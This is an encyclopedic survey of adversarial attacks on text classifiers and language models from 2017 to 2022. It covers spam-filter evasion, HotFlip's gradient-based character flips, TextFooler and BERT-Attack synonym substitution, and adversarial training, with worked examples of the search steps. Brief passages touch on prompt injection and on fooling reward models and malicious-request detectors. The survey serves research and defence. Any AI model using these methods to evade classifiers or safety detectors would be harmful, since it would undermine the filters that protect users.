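# Adversarial attacks on language models before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

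## Text models and adversarial examples: the background

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The term comes from image recognition, where *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for pictures with pixel changes that people could hardly see. A network that had correctly recognized the original pictures labeled the altered ones as ostriches. From 2017, a growing number of researchers looked for comparable inputs in language. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they had made text models fail with misspellings, synonyms, misleading sentences, strings of nonsense and ordinary prompts.

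Researchers attacked two kinds of language model. The first kind labels text, translates it or answers questions about it. A sentiment classifier, for example, marks a film review as positive or negative, and a reading-comprehension model picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. These models normally fail by giving a wrong answer, so anyone who has the right answers can count the failures. The second kind, generative language models, continues text or holds a conversation by repeatedly producing a likely next piece of text and appending it. Most openings have many acceptable continuations, so a failure usually means an output that somebody does not want, such as an insult, and researchers have to decide in each study what to count.

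### From recurrent networks to ChatGPT

Around 2016, the usual neural model for text was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word or character at a time. At each step it updates its state, a list of numbers, using the new item and the previous state. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, name two breakthroughs that reached language processing in those years. One was sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. The other was attention, which weights the parts of the input by their relevance to the current output. In 2017, researchers at Google built the Transformer, a network that relied on attention instead of recurrence.

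Google's BERT, published in 2018, was a Transformer for labeling and reading text. Google trained it on large amounts of text with some of the words hidden, and other developers then adapted it to their own tasks with far fewer labeled examples. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and the much larger GPT-3 (2020) were Transformers for continuing text. Users could often get GPT-3 to do a task by describing it in the prompt. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*, a Weights & Biases report from that day, describes ChatGPT as based on InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released that January to follow instructions better than GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) said ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests.

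### What a model does with a sentence

A classifier that should label the review "The plot was dull" as negative first splits the text into tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. If it uses words, this review has four tokens. The classifier then turns each token into numbers. The simplest way is to use a one-hot vector. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, "dull" becomes a list of 10,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the position assigned to "dull". This identifies the word but doesn't show which words are similar, because "dull" is exactly as far from "boring" as from "wonderful". Models therefore convert the vector into an embedding, a much shorter list of learned numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have embeddings that lie close together. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a film-review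 classifier with a 10,000-word dictionary and embeddings of 128 numbers.

The classifier uses the embeddings to compute a probability for each label. The loss measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the correct label is "negative", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. The gradient describes how quickly the loss rises or falls as each number in a chosen set changes. Developers compute it with respect to the model's parameters, which they adjust to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For the word "dull", this gives 128 slopes, one for each number in its embedding. The attacker then looks for a change to the input that increases the loss.

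### Spam filters

People were attacking text classifiers well before 2017. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to work on the security of simpler learning algorithms. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can keep the sales pitch and add innocent words until the total drops below that threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this as a game between spammer and filter. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. A filter designed to counter the spammer's best strategy missed 93 of the padded messages.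 The simulated spammer knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005) called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied attackers who can only send messages and see which ones the filter flags. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested filters trained on mail from Hotmail users. Adding 150 or fewer words, chosen by educated guesswork, got half of the blocked spam through. Attackers who could learn from test messages needed only 30 words to do the same. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so much spam already contained them.

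The two assumptions about the spammer's knowledge correspond to what researchers now call white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Some systems return only a label, so the attacker can't tell whether an edit has helped until the label changes. Others also return a probability, which shifts slightly with each edit and shows whether the search is making progress. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong output, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong output. The two are the same when there are only two labels.

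### The image recipe, and why it fails on text

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, with every pixel still inside its permitted range. That meant a slow optimization for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced it to one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

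J is the loss of a model with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, and η is the change added to the image. Each pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. In one demonstration ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such a small change matters because its effects add up. If a model multiplies n pixel values by weights of average size m and sums the results, the step shifts the sum by ε × m × n, and in a photograph n can run to hundreds of thousands. Innocent words in a spam message work in much the same way, through many small weights with the same sign. Researchers had earlier suspected that networks were vulnerable because they were too irregular rather than too linear. Huq and Pervin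 (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, list further explanations, none of which had won general agreement.

The recipe for adversarial examples relies on two properties of images that text lacks: pixel values can change by very small amounts, and a small enough change doesn't alter the correct answer.

If embeddings had only two coordinates, "dull" in the earlier example, "The plot was dull", might be at (−0.60, 0.10). If the loss rises as the first coordinate increases and the second decreases, an image-style step of 0.01 in each leads to (−0.59, 0.09). No word is likely to have that embedding, so the attacker has to jump to an actual word. That word may be far away, and slopes measured at "dull" may be a poor guide there.

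Papernot and colleagues faced this problem. Their white-box procedure takes a word in the review, calculates the direction in which each coordinate of its embedding should move, and substitutes the dictionary word that lies most nearly in that direction. It repeats this with other words until the label flips. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 reviews, with an average of about 9 replacements in a 71-word review. But the classifier had been trained on these same reviews and labeled only 78% of unseen reviews correctly even without an attack, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on new text. The procedure also did nothing to preserve grammar or meaning. In a review containing "I wouldn't rent this one", it replaced "I" with "Excellent". HotFlip, which appeared at the end of 2017, used gradients to choose changes as small as a single character.

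A substitution like that is also easy to notice. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that people notice an altered character or word much more readily than altered pixels. A harder problem, for attackers and for anyone interpreting their results, is that changing one word can change the right answer. Replacing "dull" with "tedious" keeps the review negative, but replacing it with "subtle" arguably makes it positive, in which case a classifier that switches to "positive" has made no mistake.

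### Too sensitive and too stable

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited the fact that small edits can change a text's meaning. They called a model oversensitive if its output changes when the meaning has not, which is the weakness image attacks exploit, and overstable if its output stays the same when the meaning has changed. They gave the example of two sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The facts are unrelated, but the wording is so similar that a model that mostly matches words may treat the sentences as equivalent. Their attack added an irrelevant sentence of this kind to a paragraph.

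In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) describe an example of overstability in BERT. Given a passage about a Spanish attack on a French fort, BERT correctly answered that the new name of Fort Caroline was San Mateo, with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99, even though its training data had included unanswerable questions and an option to give no answer. Training a model to keep its output stable is therefore not a general defence, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would also be stable.

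Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) responded to the same concern in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* with a test that involves no attacker. Experts made small edits to items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. For example, they might turn a hostile film review into a friendly one while keeping most of its wording. A model counted as consistent on a group of variants only if it got all of them right. Models performed up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original test sets. Gardner and colleagues called adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite", because an attack, as they define it, changes the model's decision but not the right answer. The Oppenheimer question would not qualify under that definition. Welbl and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any input that somebody has searched out because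 the model fails on it. This sense is more useful for the years up to 2022. Contrast sets fall outside it because their makers deliberately kept models out of the editing.

### Success rates, transfer and adversarial training

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker intended. It depends heavily on how long the attacker searches and on what counts as a success. When Welbl and colleagues swapped words in questions for others of the same grammatical class, they succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a small search and on 95% with a larger one. Of 100 successes they inspected by hand, only 51% were well-formed questions with a different answer or no answer. The rest were ungrammatical, incoherent or still had the original answer. Swapping names instead of words succeeded less often, but 84% of the successes they inspected were valid.

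An attack transfers if inputs made against one model also make another model fail. A black-box attacker can therefore build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes attacks as transferring between models that differ in both architecture and training data, but the rate varies widely. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, altered images made against one model produced error rates from 2% to 87.1% on another. The highest rate came from two simple linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting.

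Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs, with the correct labels, so that it resists them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images of digits and on freshly attacked ones, and the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same attack method as the training. The changes to the images were clearly visible (ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), but people could still read the digits. On the images that still fooled the model, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

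Goyal and colleagues found that most work on defenses for text relied on some form of adversarial training, such as adding altered sentences to the training data or using human-in-the-loop methods. Adversarial training needs correct labels, but an automatic attack normally gives the altered sentence the same label as the original. If an attack changes "The plot was dull" to "The plot was subtle" and the new sentence is added to the training set as a negative review, the model learns an error.

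## HotFlip: choosing character changes by gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack that ranks every possible single-character change to a text by how much it should raise a classifier's loss. The ranking takes one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) tested the attack mainly on a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time. One story reported that Soweto was marking its 100th birthday in "a mood of optimism", and the classifier labeled it "World" with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labeled it "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

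Earlier attacks had made less use of the gradient. The film-review attack by Papernot and colleagues looked for a replacement word in roughly the direction the gradient indicated, however far away that word was. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) used the size of the gradient to find the 50 "hot characters" in a text, and then the words that contained at least three of them. The size of the gradient shows where a text is sensitive to changes but not which replacement to use, whereas HotFlip scores the position and the replacement together.

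### A flip as a vector

A character-level classifier represents each position in a text as a one-hot vector. With an alphabet of 70 characters, a 200-character text becomes 14,000 numbers, of which 200 are 1 and the rest 0. Replacing character a with character b at position i changes this input by a vector v with −1 at position i's entry for a, +1 at its entry for b, and 0 everywhere else.

If the loss J changed along a straight line, multiplying its gradient by v would give the exact rise in loss. It doesn't, but the product serves as an estimate:

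J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

Nearly all the entries of v are zero, so only two partial derivatives remain, and the one for the old character is subtracted from the one for the new. The derivative for b exists even though b isn't in the text, because it measures how the loss would start to change if b's entry rose from 0. A single backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient, gives all 14,000 derivatives. The attacker then looks for the pair of characters with the largest difference.

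Every change that HotFlip scores results in a real character, whereas a gradient step like those used on images may not. The estimated effect on the loss can still be far off, because HotFlip computes the gradient at the original character.

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was dull" a 0.9 probability of being negative, which is a loss of about 0.11. This table shows invented derivatives for two letters of "dull" and three possible replacements.

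| Letter to replace | Derivative for the letter itself | For b | For f | For k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (first) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| l (last) | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The largest estimated rise is 1.30 − 0.20 = 1.10, for turning "dull" into "full". But "full" is a real word with a different meaning, and Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary. The best remaining change is "dulk", at 0.40 − (−0.40) = 0.80. The derivative for k is higher at the start of the word, but the attacker must also subtract the derivative for the letter it replaces, so the estimate for "kull" is only 0.50.

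A rise of 0.80 would bring the loss to 0.91 and lower the probability of "negative" to about 0.40, enough to change the label. The attacker runs the classifier on "dulk" to check. If the real loss is only 0.60, "negative" still has a probability of 0.55, and the attacker needs another change.

### Insertions, deletions and several changes

Ebrahimi and colleagues treated insertions and deletions as chains of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attacker flips the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the empty fifth slot to "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips, because each later letter moves one place left and the last slot becomes empty. The estimate for an edit is the sum of the differences for its flips. Longer chains have longer vectors, so the researchers divided each sum by √(2N), the length of a vector that represents N flips.

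One change is often not enough to fool the model. A greedy attacker makes the best change, recalculates the gradient on the new text and repeats. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step. With a beam of 10, the attacker calculates the gradient for each of 10 texts, scores their possible next changes and keeps the 10 best sequences of changes. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimated rises in loss, each calculated from the text just before that change. A change that looks mediocre alone can therefore be kept and combined with a better one.

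For a beam of width b and a budget of r changes, this takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact effect of every change would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, a budget of 20, 200 characters of text and an alphabet of 70, this method needs about 200 forward passes, compared with about 2.8 million for exact measurement.

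Faster hardware has since made it possible to try every one-character edit, at least on small models. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, counted up to 85,686 variants of one news text made by a single insertion, deletion or replacement. Checking all of a text's variants took an average of 15 to 29 seconds on a classifier with one convolutional layer, but checking every pair of edits took too long to finish.

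### The news experiment

The news stories came from AG's News, which has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts in four equal classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. The classifier was a CharCNN-LSTM. Its convolutional layer builds a representation of each word from patterns in short runs of characters, and a recurrent network then processes the words in order. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters.

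Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test set. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. With the confidence threshold at 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about 8 in a 200-character text. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and a black-box attacker making random character changes did worse still.

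The researchers traced the weakness to how the model builds words from characters. When they changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the model's new representation included "moral" and "coral". The nearest words to "pas!t" included "pasturing" and "pastor". A word-level model would treat these strings as unknown words, but a character-level model assigns each one a meaning, which is often wrong.

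To test whether people could still understand the altered texts, the researchers had crowd workers sort 600 stories by topic, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones, all of which had fooled the classifier. The edits did little to hide the topic from people. The test did not measure whether readers noticed the edits, and some, such as a capital P in the middle of a sentence, are easy to see.

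Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tested HotFlip on a classifier trained to spot toxic Wikipedia comments. Making the classifier miss a toxic comment took an average of 56 random flips, 13.8 with greedy HotFlip, and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Most of the wider beam's benefit came from the roughly 15% of comments that consisted mainly of repeated profanities. On the other 85%, greedy search needed 2.24 flips and the beam of 10 needed 2.16, so the gradient mattered far more than the wider search for ordinary comments. Gil and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices. The best version needed about 5 flips per comment and ran 19 to 39 times as fast as HotFlip with beams of 5 and 10.

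### How good the estimate is

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, compared estimated and actual rises in loss after flipping one character in every word of German test sentences. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the sentences. They judged this good enough for ranking changes. The estimates varied less than the actual rises.

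The estimate is less reliable when the attacker replaces whole tokens and must choose among tens of thousands of candidates instead of dozens. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, attacked systems that retrieve passages for search queries. The replacement with the highest estimate was the best one only 9% of the time and among the top ten 58% of the time. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes such errors to the straight-line approximation getting worse as the new token lies further from the old one. Later methods that reused HotFlip's step to find trigger phrases and prompts made up for this by running the model on many highly ranked candidates and keeping whichever worked best.

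Gil and colleagues found that the same remedy also helped with character changes. When they used the gradient only to make a shortlist and then measured the real loss, the average number of flips fell from 4.5 to 3.2, but the attack took nearly three times as long.

Some researchers also used HotFlip to find out which words a model relies on, assuming that the words it changes first matter most. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) showed that this can mislead. When a sentiment model was deliberately altered so that its gradients emphasized common words such as "the", HotFlip tried those words first and produced nonsensical substitutions. Misleading gradients can also make a model look harder to attack than it is, because a white-box attacker who follows them makes ineffective changes.

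### Adversarial training on real text

Because HotFlip was fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. For each training story, they calculated the gradient once, flipped the highest-scoring 20% of characters in one step, and trained the classifier to give the altered story its original label. The experiment with crowd workers suggests that this label was usually still correct. The researchers used only flips in training and testing because insertions and deletions took longer to generate.

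HotFlip compared training on character changes chosen by gradient with training on random character changes and with a method by Miyato and colleagues that adds noise to the embeddings. The noise follows the gradient but doesn't correspond to any actual text.

| Training | Error on clean stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
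| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training reduced the attack's success rate the most and slightly improved accuracy on clean stories, by about 47 of the 7,600 in the test set, but more than two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The test attack was stronger than the training attack because it used beam search and recalculated the gradient after each change, so it could find combinations of edits that work well together. The training attack chose all its flips from one gradient, as if each had no effect on the others. Using beam search in training would have required many more passes through the model for every story. The test attack also had the advantage of a fixed target, the finished classifier.

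A low success rate shows only that a particular search failed. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher tried to prove that no edit would work, by calculating a limit on how far a character edit can shift a classifier's scores. For a small classifier that labeled 74.80% of AG's News texts correctly, they could guarantee the correct label after any single edit for 38.80% of texts, and after any two edits for 13.93%. Checking every single edit showed that 62.07% of texts were safe against one edit, so the proof method missed many of them. The method also doesn't cover Transformers.

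### Mistranslating on purpose

In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation system translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". Ebrahimi and colleagues cited the case in their 2018 study of translation, noting that the system had confused two words that differ by one character. They extended HotFlip to models that translate French, German and Czech talks into English, and added a fourth operation, swapping neighboring characters. They also changed the beam search to rank each sequence of changes by its actual loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next change, which worked better than adding up estimates alone.

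The gradient helped little when the attacker only wanted to ruin a translation. When an attack changed every word once, output quality collapsed whether it chose the edits by gradient or at random. For swaps in German and Czech, random choice did slightly more damage. The gradient helped much more when the attacker wanted a specific error. To remove a chosen word from a translation from French, the gradient-based attack changed an average of 1.9 characters, and the random attack 7.7. But the two attacks took about equally long to run, because calculating and sorting gradients adds work.

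Replacing a word in the output with a chosen word was harder. In one successful attack, misspelling the German word for "psychotherapist" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation. The chosen word was usually the model's second most likely. When it was the hundredth most likely, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

Adversarial training worked well here and took only three times as long as ordinary training. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. On French, the ordinary model scored 37.54 on clean text and 5.36 under the white-box attack. After white-box training, the scores were 37.15 and 31.94. This recovery looks far better than the one on news stories, but the test attack was no stronger than the training attack, since both changed all the words at once from a single gradient. Against extreme random noise,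 the model with white-box training scored only 7.78. A model trained on a mixture of white-box edits, random noise and natural misspellings scored above 30 on clean text and under both kinds of attack.

### Models that read tokens

HotFlip's character gradients work only if a model has a separate input for each character. BERT and most later language models read longer tokens, so changing one letter can split a word into different pieces, and that change has no derivative. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore returned to measuring the actual loss instead of estimating it from gradients. Their attack, Charmer, replaces each character in turn with a space to find the 20 most sensitive positions, then tries every character there. It fooled a BERT sentiment classifier on every review that the model had labeled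 correctly, with an average of 1.47 edits. A faster version fooled Llama 2-Chat, a chat model from Meta that they used as a classifier, on 95.47%. Charmer searches for the rare edit that works, whereas *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that current language models are surprisingly robust to ordinary character noise.

Training BERT on Charmer's edits cut the success rate of character attacks from 64.02% to 20.34%. It had no effect on an attack that replaces whole words, which still succeeded about 95% of the time. It also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 92.43% to 87.20%, so developers cannot count on the small gain in clean accuracy that HotFlip training brought on news stories.

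Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied HotFlip training to reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The attacker edits a bad answer until it outscores a good one. HotFlip training reduced the success rate of HotFlip attacks from 95.3% to 68.3% and slightly improved the model's loss on clean data, much as it had on news stories. Against replacements suggested by another language model, the success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97%, but the attack needed an average of 76 steps instead of 49. After the same training, HotFlip attacks on models that retrieve passages still succeeded every time, in slightly more steps. Because they gave the attacker up to 512 steps, they judged robustness against such edits mainly by how many steps an attack needed. They warned that lower limits can make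 a defense look stronger than it is.

Searching for real text during training takes so much computation that researchers working on large generative models have returned to altering embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches over actual tokens as often impractical for this purpose. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), training on altered embeddings takes orders of magnitude less computation and still considerably improves resistance to attacks made of real text. *SecPO* (2026) reports a less favorable result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of real text attacks, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six variants that altered embeddings. This result agrees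 with the 2017 comparison but covers only one model and one training method.

### From characters to words

The HotFlip formula also works for words, with one derivative for each word in the dictionary. Because replacing a word is much more likely than misspelling it to change the correct label, Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted the replacements when they attacked a word-level sentiment classifier. The old and new words had to be the same part of speech and have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). They also ruled out replacing very common words such as "the" and swapping one form of a word for another. Under these rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changes, from 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review changed the classifier's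 label, even though the review praised only the film's title. They concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models.

Embedding similarity is an imperfect test of meaning. Another of the 41 replaced "exudes" with "infuses" in a sentence about an actor's charm, and the result is barely grammatical.

*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reversed the method, looking for changes of meaning that left a model's output the same. The models sorted requests to a digital assistant by purpose, and often assigned a known purpose to requests that fitted none. Choi and colleagues replaced the most important word in a request with an unrelated one chosen to change the loss as little as possible, and kept the result if the model still gave the old label. They then trained the model to reject these requests. On one dataset, with a quarter of the purposes known in training, this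 raised a classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 34 to 78. On a Korean dataset with three quarters known, it lowered the score by about 2 points.

The 41 examples were an early sign of a trade-off in later attacks on words. Strict rules about meaning leave few successes, while looser rules produce many that may not be valid. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of TextGrad, a gradient-based word attack whose own developers reported that 56.5% of its attacks changed the sentence's meaning.

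## Synonym substitution and the problem of preserved meaning

A black-box attacker cannot see the model's gradients and must use its outputs to guide word replacement. In most of these attacks, the attacker first deletes each word in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it. Starting with the most important word, the attacker then lists possible replacements, drops those that seem to damage the grammar or the meaning, and queries the model with the rest. If no replacement changes the label, the attacker keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

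TextFooler, the best known of these attacks, fooled BERT on most texts, whereas HotFlip's word replacements had produced only 41 adversarial examples. The two attacks had different rules for which replacements kept the meaning, and researchers soon asked how much of TextFooler's success came from its rules.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It attacks models that return a probability along with each label. The importance of a word w in a text X with the correct label Y is the drop in the probability of Y when the attacker deletes w:

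I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

The attacker scores each word by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of the original label falls. If the deletion changes the label, the attacker adds the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Deleting "plot" lowers that to 0.86, so "plot" scores 0.04. Deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.45 and changes the label to "positive", whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.55, so "dull" scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The attacker skips very common words such as "the", because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

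The attacker next looks up as many as 50 of the nearest words to "dull" in a set of embeddings, ignoring any with a cosine similarity below 0.7. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together because people use them in similar sentences, so the attacker uses a set adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Suppose the list includes "boring", "drab", "blunt" and "bore". A part-of-speech filter removes "bore". A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then converts the original and altered sentences into vectors to measure their similarity. The attacker drops "blunt" because the sentence containing it isn't similar enough to the original.

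The attacker then queries the classifier with the remaining candidates. If "boring" gives a 0.93 probability of "negative" and "drab" gives 0.64, neither changes the label, so the attacker keeps "drab" and turns to "plot". Replacing it with "story" might lower the probability to 0.47, and the attack ends with "The story was drab". When several candidates change the label, the attacker picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original.

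### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. Five of the datasets were for classification. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, test entailment, where the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This table shows the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
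|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

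The attack needed about five to eight queries per word. BERT was slightly more robust than older convolutional and recurrent networks, whose accuracy on whole film reviews fell to between 0 and 0.3%. On the fake-news data, the attack easily made real articles look fake but was much less effective at making fake articles look real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

Jin and colleagues' full attack, which ranked the words to choose which to change, cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the sentence encoder from the full attack lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, but made the replacements worse. One attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the encoder and to "melrose mise" without it.

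The examples transferred moderately well to other models. SNLI examples that had fooled BERT lowered the accuracy of two other networks to 58.2% and 54.6%. On whole film reviews, other networks still correctly labeled about 85% of the examples that had fooled BERT.

Two native English speakers judged 100 film-review sentences altered to fool a recurrent network and 100 SNLI sentences altered to fool BERT. On a five-point scale, the average grammar score fell from 4.22 to 4.01 for the film reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI. The judges gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 92% of cases for the film reviews and 85% for SNLI. They also rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 and 0.86. These are good scores, but Jin and colleagues acknowledged recurring errors. One substitution broke the grammar by changing "One man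 shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the right answer in an entailment task, because a running kid need not be a girl.

### Genetic search and replacements from a language model

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues attacked text classifiers with synonyms a year before TextFooler, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most promising ones and adds random changes over many rounds. The algorithm can therefore drop a replacement that looked good early on, whereas TextFooler settles one word at a time and cannot go back. The attack also used a language model to reject replacements that made a sentence improbable.

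TextFooler reportedly fooled a recurrent network on 99.7% of film reviews by changing 5.1% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. But the two attacks differed in both their search and their rules. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) list the minimum similarity between swapped words as 0.75 for the genetic attack and 0.5 for TextFooler, lower than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' TextFooler paper. When they ran both searches under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search fooled BERT on 95.0% of film-review sentences, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's search. They concluded that TextFooler had looked stronger because its rules were looser. However, its search needed 77 queries per text, while the genetic search needed 3,226.

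BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacement words that suit the surrounding sentence, whereas TextFooler looks for neighbors of a word in a fixed set of embeddings. This should produce fewer oddities like "testify the ransom money". It also creates a new risk, because a word can suit the sentence but mean the opposite of the original. For example, "The plot was boring" is as natural as "The plot was brilliant".

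*WADBERT* (2026) compared the two kinds of replacement on a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. TextFooler's nearest-neighbor replacements were less effective, giving it the lowest success rate of the attacks tested. BERT-Attack's altered requests had similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets, but such scores do not guarantee that a request is still valid or harmful, so one that gets past the detector may be useless to the attacker.

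### Asking people about meaning

Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier surveys were wrong to ask people whether two sentences were "similar". People tend to say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new label.

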